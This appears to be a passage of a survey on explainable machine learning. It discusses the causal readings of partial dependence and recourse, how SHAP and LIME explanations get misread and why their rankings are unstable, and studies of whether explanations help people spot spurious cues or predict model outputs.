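In *Causal Interpretations of Black-Box Models* (2019), Zhao and Hastie examine when a model's response does reveal an effect on the outcome. They start with the partial dependence plot, which is made by setting one column to the same value in every row, averaging the model's predictions, and repeating this for other values. This average has the same formula as back-door adjustment, Pearl's method for calculating causal effects from data without an experiment.

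The plot shows a causal effect only if the model predicts the outcome well and the investigator has a causal diagram that justifies the calculation. The other columns must account for every back-door path, meaning every source of correlation between the feature and the outcome other than the feature's own effect. None of those columns may be an effect of the feature.

The second loan world shows why this works. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 people have a payday loan, and 100 of those have lost their jobs. Among the 800 without a payday loan, 80 have lost their jobs. With or without a payday loan, half of the people who lost their jobs default, and so do 10% of the rest. The default rate is then 30% (60 of 200) with a payday loan and 14% (112 of 800) without one. A model with only the payday column would show an effect of 16 percentage points. If job loss were added as a second column, an accurate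 model would predict the same risk with and without a payday loan, and the plot would correctly be flat.

A hidden cause does not always make the calculation wrong. Janzing and colleagues describe a case in which a hidden cause makes three features correlated but affects the outcome only through them. Adjusting for two of the features is then enough to find the effect of the third, even if the hidden cause is not measured. Job loss is a harder case because it can lead to default in ways the lender has not recorded.

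Adding a column can also move the model's response further from the causal effect. If payday loans cause default by draining people's savings, and the table records savings after the loan, then changing the payday entry while leaving savings unchanged would miss that effect.

### Advice for the applicant

Advice on how to get a different decision is called recourse. Watson distinguishes explanations of a model, which can usually treat the features as independent, from explanations of the system around it, where changing one feature can change others. Recourse belongs to the second kind because the applicant has to act in the world before reapplying.

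Such questions need a three-step calculation, which Karimi and colleagues set out in their work on recourse in 2020 and 2021. The first step is to infer the person's unrecorded circumstances from what is known. The second is to make the proposed change, and the third is to work out its consequences with those circumstances held fixed.

Suppose savings equal 0.3 times monthly income plus an amount that differs from person to person. The applicant earns $3,000 a month and has $1,200 in savings, so the personal amount is $300. If monthly income rose to $4,000, savings would eventually rise to $1,500, and the score would reach 50 − 20 + 30 = 60. Earning more would therefore get this applicant a loan, even though income is not an input to the model and marginal replacement would attribute none of the score to it.

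This requires stronger assumptions than causal Shapley values do. The investigator must know the equation linking income to savings, and must assume that the applicant's personal amount stays the same and that the lender keeps the same model until the applicant returns. An approximate equation may still give better advice than ignoring the link, but its accuracy limits how good the advice can be.

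Recourse aims to change the lender's decision, so it does not require knowing what causes default. For the same reason, following the advice may not make the loan safer. In the world where job losses cause default, saving $100 and paying off the payday loan would get the applicant approved without reducing the risk of default.

### Explanations read as facts about data

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined 150 papers in which business researchers had applied LIME, SHAP or both to a model. Of these papers, 42% clearly treated the explanation as a fact about the data, for example by writing that a feature "has a positive impact" on the outcome when its SHAP value was positive. Another 15% were ambiguous. Of the papers with the clear error, 76% came from journals that Ragodos and colleagues ranked as top. Some gave practical advice,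 such as telling hotel managers to plan their services around the features with high SHAP values.

Ragodos and colleagues tested whether such readings are at least roughly right by simulating 5,000 loan applications with ten features. They decided the approvals with a linear formula plus some noise, so they knew how strongly each feature mattered. They trained a neural network that was 86% accurate, then explained its prediction for an applicant they called John. SHAP ranked John's lack of missed payments first, although the formula gave credit score the largest weight. It also gave being married a negative value, although the formula gave it a small positive weight.

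These two mismatches probably have different causes. For a linear model, SHAP gives even a heavily weighted feature little credit if the applicant's value for it is close to average. John had no missed payments, while the average applicant had about 12, so ranking missed payments first can be correct if the ranking isn't read as a list of weights. But John is married and only about half of the applicants are, so the true formula would give marriage a small positive value. The negative value from SHAP more likely reflects an error in what the network learned or in the estimate.

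Across 100 simulated applicants, neither LIME nor SHAP reliably recovered the signs or the ranking of the true weights, though LIME did better. Switching off LIME's binning, as Ragodos and colleagues did, brings its coefficients closer to slopes. Dividing each SHAP value by the feature's distance from its average helped, as did averaging the explanations of several accurate models, but neither solved the problem.

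The true weights in this test describe how the outcome varies with each feature, and Ragodos and colleagues point out that such effects are not necessarily causal. The business papers had therefore often already made a mistake, apart from any question of causation. Ragodos and colleagues recommend using explanations to suggest hypotheses about the data and then testing those hypotheses by other means.

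### Rankings that change when the model is retrained

If an explanation were a fact about the world, it should not depend on the random seed used in training. *The Attribution Impossibility* tested this on 77 public datasets, using 20 XGBoost models (a type of boosted decision trees) per dataset that differed only in their random seeds. It ranked the features by their average absolute SHAP value over many rows, then compared pairs of features whose correlation was above 0.5 or below −0.5.

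In 52 of the datasets (68%), at least one such pair changed order in more than 10% of the models, meaning at least three of the 20 disagreed with the majority. The share was 35% for datasets with fewer than 20 features and 93% for the rest. Part of this difference is expected, because a single unstable pair was enough for a dataset to count and datasets with more features contain more pairs. The 68% also doesn't mean that most rankings are unstable throughout.

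These were global rankings, averaged over many rows, whereas a perturbation explanation usually concerns one prediction. The paper argues that rankings for single predictions are, on average, at least as unstable as global ones. It assumes that averaging over rows reduces the noise but leaves the gap between two features unchanged. For an applicant with an extreme income and ordinary debt, that gap may be much larger than average, so that applicant's ranking could be stable.

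Pairs of features are most unstable when they are closely correlated and similarly important. The paper's example is income and debt-to-income ratio in a credit model, where either could come out as the main reason for a rejection, depending on the random seed. A lender that retrained its model could then send the same applicant a different reason, even though neither the applicant nor the data had changed.

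Each reason may be correct for the model that produced it, but the two rankings cannot both be the correct ranking of what causes default. The paper recommends averaging SHAP values over about 25 models and reporting features as tied when their ranks cannot be separated. The average is a more stable summary of what models trained on the data tend to use. It is less suitable for explaining a rejection to an applicant, because only one of those models made the decision.

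### Is explaining the model enough?

Two position papers from 2026 argue that the field needs a different target. Karimi, in a paper subtitled *Explainable AI is Causality in Disguise*, attributes the field's disagreements to its failure to look for the causal model of the system in question. He proves that knowing the true causal model is necessary and sufficient for accurate and complete answers to six questions about data, models and decisions.

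The theorems are weaker than they sound. Karimi defines an accurate and complete answer as one that matches the true causal model, and the proof of necessity assumes that the six questions can distinguish any two causal models. Karimi denies that this is circular and compares the true causal model to the best possible classifier, an ideal that researchers can approach without reaching. Approaching the true causal model may be hard, because data alone often leave several causal diagrams possible, and hidden common causes can make the inferred diagram wrong.

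It also matters which system the causal model describes. Karimi distinguishes questions about the world, such as why most successful applicants are male, from questions about how a model works. For questions about how a model works, perturbation methods already run causal experiments on the right system, the model itself.

Afroogh and colleagues, a group of more than 40 researchers that includes Karimi, criticize explainable AI (XAI) more broadly. They write that "by default, XAI explains the model, not the world", and that companies still market these explanations for medicine, finance and other fields where people need to know about the world. Words such as "reasons" and "decision factors" encourage readers to infer real causes. The business papers that Ragodos and colleagues collected show that even researchers make this inference.

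They go too far in saying that when LIME highlights age in a loan decision, it points only to a potential statistical association. That is a fair warning about age and creditworthiness, but LIME gets its result by changing the age entry. Within the limits of its surrogate, the result is therefore evidence that the entry has a causal effect on the score.

Both papers largely grant that explaining the model is a legitimate aim, though a smaller one. Karimi accepts that explanations without a causal model of the world may be enough for finding patterns, biases or anomalies. Afroogh and colleagues value the same tools for debugging, and propose keeping the technical study of models as a separate field that makes no claims about the world. They would rather have qualified experts assess the decisions themselves by checking a system's outputs against real outcomes.

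Afroogh and colleagues ask why a field concerned only with models should seek the trust of doctors and other experts. One answer is that experts can supply knowledge the model lacks. A loan officer who learns that a payday loan lowered an applicant's score by 20 points can ask why the applicant took out the loan, and may hear about a lost job that isn't in the lender's data. A regulator can test whether age affected a rejection by changing the age on the application and running the model again, whether or not age is related to default.

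## Finding a classifier that relies on the wrong cue

Developers often hope that explanations will reveal a problem nobody suspected. This is harder than testing an existing suspicion, as a regulator does by changing the age on an application. Developers are usually looking for spurious cues, features that go with the label in the training data but have no stable connection to it. Padmanabhan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare*, cite a pneumonia detector that relied on hospital-specific marks in chest X-rays instead of signs of disease.

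Ordinary testing tends to miss such cues because the test data usually comes from the same source as the training data and contains them too. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a case in which patients' ID numbers were strongly correlated with the label in both the training and test data. An explanation that listed the ID number among the reasons for a diagnosis would immediately reveal the problem.

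Some wrong cues take expertise to recognise. Padmanabhan and colleagues also cite a model that associated asthma with a lower risk of complications because it did not account for the aggressive care that asthma patients typically receive. A doctor who saw "asthma" lowering a patient's risk would be alarmed, but a programmer might accept it.

Someone looking for spurious cues picks some predictions, reads their explanations, and forms a hypothesis about what the classifier is using. They then test the hypothesis by editing inputs, remove the cue from the training data, and retrain.

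### Choosing which predictions to read

People have time to read only a few explanations, and a cue can appear in an explanation only if it is present in the input being explained. If a hospital tag appears in 2% of X-rays, a random sample of ten has only an 18% chance of including one. It takes 149 X-rays to raise the chance to 95%.

Ribeiro and colleagues' SP-LIME (the letters stand for "submodular pick") looks for a small set of inputs whose explanations cover many important features. It first runs LIME on every candidate input. For text, the importance of word j is

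I_j = √(Σ_i |W_ij|),

where W_ij is the coefficient of word j in the explanation of document i. SP-LIME then adds one document at a time, always the one whose explanation brings in the most importance from words not yet covered. This shortcut always achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

Suppose there are six documents, and each coefficient is 0 or 1:

| Document | "God" | "Posting" | A writer's surname |
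|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Importance | 2 | 2 | 1 |

SP-LIME first picks document 1 (or 2, which ties with it), because its two words have a total importance of 4. It then picks document 4, the only remaining document that adds a new word, the surname. Those two explanations show all three words, which a random pair of explanations would do only 27% of the time.

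The square root helps rare cues, because a word that matters in 100 documents counts only ten times as much as a word that matters in one. But the method can still miss a rare cue when the reader wants just a few explanations. It also takes many queries, five million to explain 1,000 documents with 5,000 samples each. Ribeiro and colleagues left the rule for images to future work, because it needs a measure of importance that can compare superpixels from different photographs.

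Ribeiro et al. first tested SP-LIME with simulated users. They added ten artificial features to product reviews. In the training and validation data, each feature appeared in 10% of one class and 20% of the other, but in the test data it appeared in 10% of both. They then trained pairs of random forests that were almost equally accurate on the validation data but differed by at least five percentage points on the test data. The simulated user distrusted any artificial feature that appeared in an explanation, and chose the forest with fewer predictions that depended on those features. SP-LIME led to the right choice more often than LIME on randomly picked reviews, especially when the user saw only a few explanations. The experiment tests whether the explanations contain the cue, but not whether a person would notice it, because the simulated user automatically recognised every artificial feature.

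### The newsgroup experiments

The experiments with human subjects in the 2016 paper used a classifier that sorted posts from online newsgroups into "Christianity" and "Atheism". It was 94.0% accurate on test posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction highlighted "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which have nothing to do with either subject. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training posts, and 99% of those were about atheism.

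Ribeiro and colleagues collected 819 web pages on each subject to estimate how well the classifier would do elsewhere. They trained a second classifier on a cleaned dataset, from which they had manually removed many features that would not generalise.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on new web pages |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

On the web pages, the original classifier did little better than chance. Anyone who chose between the two classifiers by accuracy on newsgroup posts would have picked the worse one.

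Ribeiro and colleagues asked crowd workers to choose between the classifiers instead. The workers had a basic knowledge of religion but no expertise in machine learning. Each saw both classifiers' explanations of six documents, with up to six words per explanation, and chose the classifier they thought would do better in the real world. Each version of the experiment had 100 workers. Most chose correctly in every version, and they did best with SP-LIME. They also did well with explanations from a simpler procedure that removes the most influential words one at a time, so exposing these cues did not require LIME.

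No group of workers saw the documents without explanations, but Ribeiro and colleagues cite an earlier study in which people looked at many mistakes on the same newsgroup data and still missed its serious problems. This suggests that reading the posts alone would not have been enough.

In the next experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier. Ten workers each read ten explanations, each listing ten words, and marked the words that the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained the classifier without those words, once for each worker, and showed each new version to five more workers. A third round brought the total to 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages improved, and the gain was larger when SP-LIME chose the documents than when they were random. Each round took 3.6 minutes on average.

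This is the best evidence in the paper for the whole procedure, because it measures accuracy on new data instead of opinions. The workers did not know the web pages existed, so they could not have chosen words to suit those pages. But the task was unusually easy in one respect, because anyone can see that "Host" has nothing to do with religion, whereas a highlighted patch of a photograph often needs interpretation.

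### Huskies, wolves and snow

In the most famous example of LIME using image patches to expose a spurious cue, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on only 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf had snow in the background and no husky did. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever the image had snow or a light background at the bottom.

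In the LIME paper's experiment, 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning saw ten predictions from a classifier that told wolves from huskies. Eight predictions were correct. In the other two, the classifier called a husky in snow a wolf and a wolf without snow a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again.

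| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The changes are large, but LIME's explanations may not account for all of them. The experiment had no control group that looked at the photographs twice without explanations, and being asked the same questions again might have made some students more suspicious. Nearly half had mentioned snow before they saw any explanation, probably because the two mistakes pointed to it. Every student also judged the same bad classifier, so losing trust was always the right response. The experiment therefore can't show whether explanations help people tell a bad classifier from a good one.

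The classifier in this experiment was a simple one built on features from the Inception network, and Ribeiro and colleagues made it bad on purpose. It is unclear whether its cue was snow or just brightness, since light backgrounds had the same effect. People sometimes retell the experiment as a discovery. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022), for example, describes it as LIME showing that Inception itself relied on snow to identify wolves.

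### Testing a suspected cue

In 2017, Fong and Vedaldi reported an example in which nobody had planted the cue. They ran their mask search on a photograph that a network had labelled "chocolate sauce", and the mask selected a spoon instead of the jar of sauce. When they edited the photograph by hand, hiding the spoon lowered the score more than hiding the jar. They then looked at some of the training photographs for this class, which seemed to contain more spoons than jars.

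The edits show that the spoon region mattered in this photograph. The explanation based on the training data is weaker. Fong and Vedaldi did not report a count, and comparing spoons with jars is not quite the right test, because a spoon helps a classifier recognise chocolate sauce only if spoons are more common in that class than in others, however rare jars are.

A further test is to add the suspected cue to inputs that lack it. Adebayo and colleagues' 2022 paper defines a spurious score for a cue and a class c:

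P(the prediction is c after adding the cue | it was not c before).

If adding a spoon to 100 photographs of other things changed 90 of the labels to "chocolate sauce", the score would be 0.9. Adding a cue also avoids leaving a grey hole in the image, but the investigator should try adding a different object for comparison, in case any addition has the same effect. Querying the classifier directly like this matters most when the suspicion comes from SHAP, because Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem also covers identifying spurious features.

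A retrained classifier may rely on another wrong cue, so it needs checking again. After the message headers were removed from the newsgroup data, the classifier used the names of frequent posters instead.

### When researchers know where to look

In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020) planted a cue and checked whether explanations would highlight it. They put every bird in front of a sky and every dog in front of a bamboo forest, then trained a small neural network to tell birds from dogs. The network identified 97% of backgrounds correctly when there was no animal, which confirmed that it had learned the cue.

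They applied 15 attribution methods, two of which, LIME and KernelSHAP, were perturbation methods. Most of the others used gradients or a modified backward pass through the network. They compared the maps for 190 images with an ideal map that marked the whole background and nothing else. The similarity measure they used is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for a random map. LIME scored 0.59, KernelSHAP 0.58 and the plain gradient 0.62. Integrated gradients scored highest, at 0.70, and two variants of the gradient scored below 0.08.

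All 15 methods scored at least 0.78 on a more lenient comparison, but that comparison weighted the ideal map by each method's own map of the empty background, so it partly compared the method with itself. On the stricter comparison, perturbation and gradient methods did about equally well, and most of them marked the background. However, the researchers knew which region to compare, and every image contained the cue.

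The same paper includes a study of 54 people that tested only gradient-based heat maps. Participants acted as quality testers and rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier for sale, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). With three types of heat map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for a sound classifier and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on a spurious cue. Most participants noticed that the second classifier's heat maps highlighted something unexpected, but some still recommended it. With other faults, such as wrong labels in the training data, participants rejected the classifier mainly because its predictions were wrong.

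### When the cue is unknown

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues studied whether someone who doesn't know the cue can find it. They planted three cues (a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes and a blurred background) in hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. They tested four gradient-based methods and two other types of explanation. TCAV measures how sensitive the classifier is to a concept for which the user supplies example images, and the other type ranks the training images that most influenced a prediction. They did not test LIME, SHAP or any other perturbation method.

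When the image contained a visible cue, the gradient-based maps usually highlighted it. Unfortunately, they also highlighted the tag when the classifier ignored it. The table shows how closely the plain gradient's maps resembled an ideal map that marks only the tag:

| Classifier | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| Does not rely on the tag | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.76 |

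For the dog photographs, the false alarm was stronger than the true alarm. Occlusion should do better here, because covering a tag that the classifier ignores should barely change the score, unless the covering itself affects the classifier's output.

Perturbation methods have no such advantage when the inspected images lack the cue. If an X-ray has no tag, there is none to remove, so the explanation cannot highlight one. Background blur is difficult to detect even when the images contain it, because replacing part of it with more blur changes almost nothing, and greying out one patch leaves the rest blurred. The gradient-based methods also struggled with blur, even when the researchers knew about it.

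Adebayo and colleagues also ran a study with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They warned some participants about possible spurious cues and told the others nothing. Participants rated dog-breed classifiers on the same scale of 1 to 5, and these were the median ratings:

| Explanation shown | Sound, no warning | Sound, warning | Spurious, no warning | Spurious, warning |
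|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gradient-based heat map (SmoothGrad) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

No type of explanation led participants to reject the spurious classifier unless they had been warned, and then only TCAV did. People who saw heat maps did rate the spurious classifier one point lower than people who saw no explanation, but a rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, and one-point differences are hard to interpret. Among the warned participants who saw no explanations, the spurious classifier got a higher median rating than the sound one.

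*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a way to compare different types of explainer when the spurious signal is unknown, and reaches the more optimistic conclusion that some may be effective at detecting it. But even a detectable difference between explanations helps only if the person reading them can recognise it as a fault.

### Predicting what a model will do

A person who understands a model should be able to predict its output, whether or not the model relies on a spurious cue. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, tested this with 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. In one task, the students studied 16 examples and then predicted the model's output on new inputs. In the other, they saw an input and the model's prediction, then predicted the model's output on an edited version of that input. They did each task first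 without explanations and then with them. Half of the model's predictions were wrong, so guessing the true label didn't help.

Without explanations, the students predicted 70.7% of the outputs correctly for a model trained on census tables and 62.7% for one trained on film reviews. This is how much each type of explanation changed their accuracy, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals:

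| Explanation | Tables | Text |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +11.3 (±8.8) | +1.0 (±9.6) |
| Anchors | +5.0 (±8.6) | +1.7 (±9.4) |
| Edits that change the prediction | +5.3 (±10.1) | −1.9 (±13.3) |
| A similar typical example | +1.7 (±10.1) | +3.7 (±9.7) |
| All four combined | +0.3 (±10.3) | +3.8 (±11.1) |

Only LIME on tables produced a clear improvement, and that result deserves some caution. If no explanation helped and the ten comparisons were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one apparently significant result. Oddly, students who saw LIME's explanations together with the other three types also hardly improved on the same tables.

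The model rated one of the film reviews, "A bittersweet film, simple in form but rich with human events", as positive. Replacing three words, including "human" with "devoid", changed the prediction to negative. LIME had given five words coefficients below 0.04 each, alongside a constant of 0.91, so nothing in the explanation suggested that the prediction would change. Explanations of text can fail in this way because LIME's samples only delete words, so they contain no information about what a new word such as "devoid" would do.

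The students also rated how well each explanation showed the reasons for a prediction. LIME got the highest average rating for both types of data, even though it barely helped with text. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that students predicted better with explanations they rated higher. Ratings are therefore a poor substitute for testing whether an explanation helps people.

### Catching individual mistakes

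Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, asked 320 people to judge whether a network had labelled a photograph correctly. Everyone saw the label and the network's confidence, and most also saw one of four types of explanation. One group saw maps from extremal perturbation, the fixed-area mask search, and another saw maps from Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method. A third group saw maps from a program that highlights the most prominent object without using the network. The fourth group saw the three most similar training photographs with the predicted label.

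| Shown with the label and confidence | Accuracy, everyday ImageNet classes | Accuracy, dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Extremal perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Most prominent object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Similar training photographs | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On the everyday classes, the heat map that ignored the network was about as useful as the two that explained it, and the differences among the three were not statistically significant. On dog breeds, people who saw extremal perturbation maps did significantly worse than those who saw no explanation. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that heat maps often cover the main object or a large part of the dog's body, whether or not the label is right. They also found that people tended to accept the network's label more often when they saw an explanation.

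These accuracies come from a difficult set of photographs in which two thirds of the labels were wrong, half of those because of noise added on purpose. On ordinary ImageNet photographs in their natural proportions, people reached 84.8% accuracy with the confidence alone and about 87% to 89% with a heat map. But the maps that ignored the network also raised accuracy into that range, so the heat maps may help by drawing attention to the object.

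Common automatic tests did not predict which heat maps would help people. For extremal perturbation, people's accuracy had almost no correlation with success in the pointing game or with how well the map overlapped the object. *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) also tested attribution methods on people, with 1,150 participants and three realistic scenarios. How useful each method was varied widely between scenarios.

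Medical studies have not settled the matter. A 2026 systematic review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias. In one of these, 35 neurosurgeons read brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% without AI to 87.7% with its predictions, then to 88.5% when SmoothGrad heat maps were added, but the last increase was not statistically significant. This agrees with Nguyen and colleagues' result for Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, where the prediction and its confidence provided most of the help.

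The 2024 study *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* included only cases in which the AI's advice was correct. Explanations that simply made people more likely to agree with the AI would have improved their accuracy in that study, but would make it harder to catch a classifier that relied on the wrong cue.

The review also covers a study in which 118 people without medical expertise each saw one of three types of explanation. Those who saw counterfactual images, which are copies of the original altered to change the classifier's prediction, reported more trust and satisfaction and showed better understanding than those who saw LIME or a heat map computed from the network's internals. A counterfactual image shows an edit together with its effect, whereas a LIME map only summarizes many edits.
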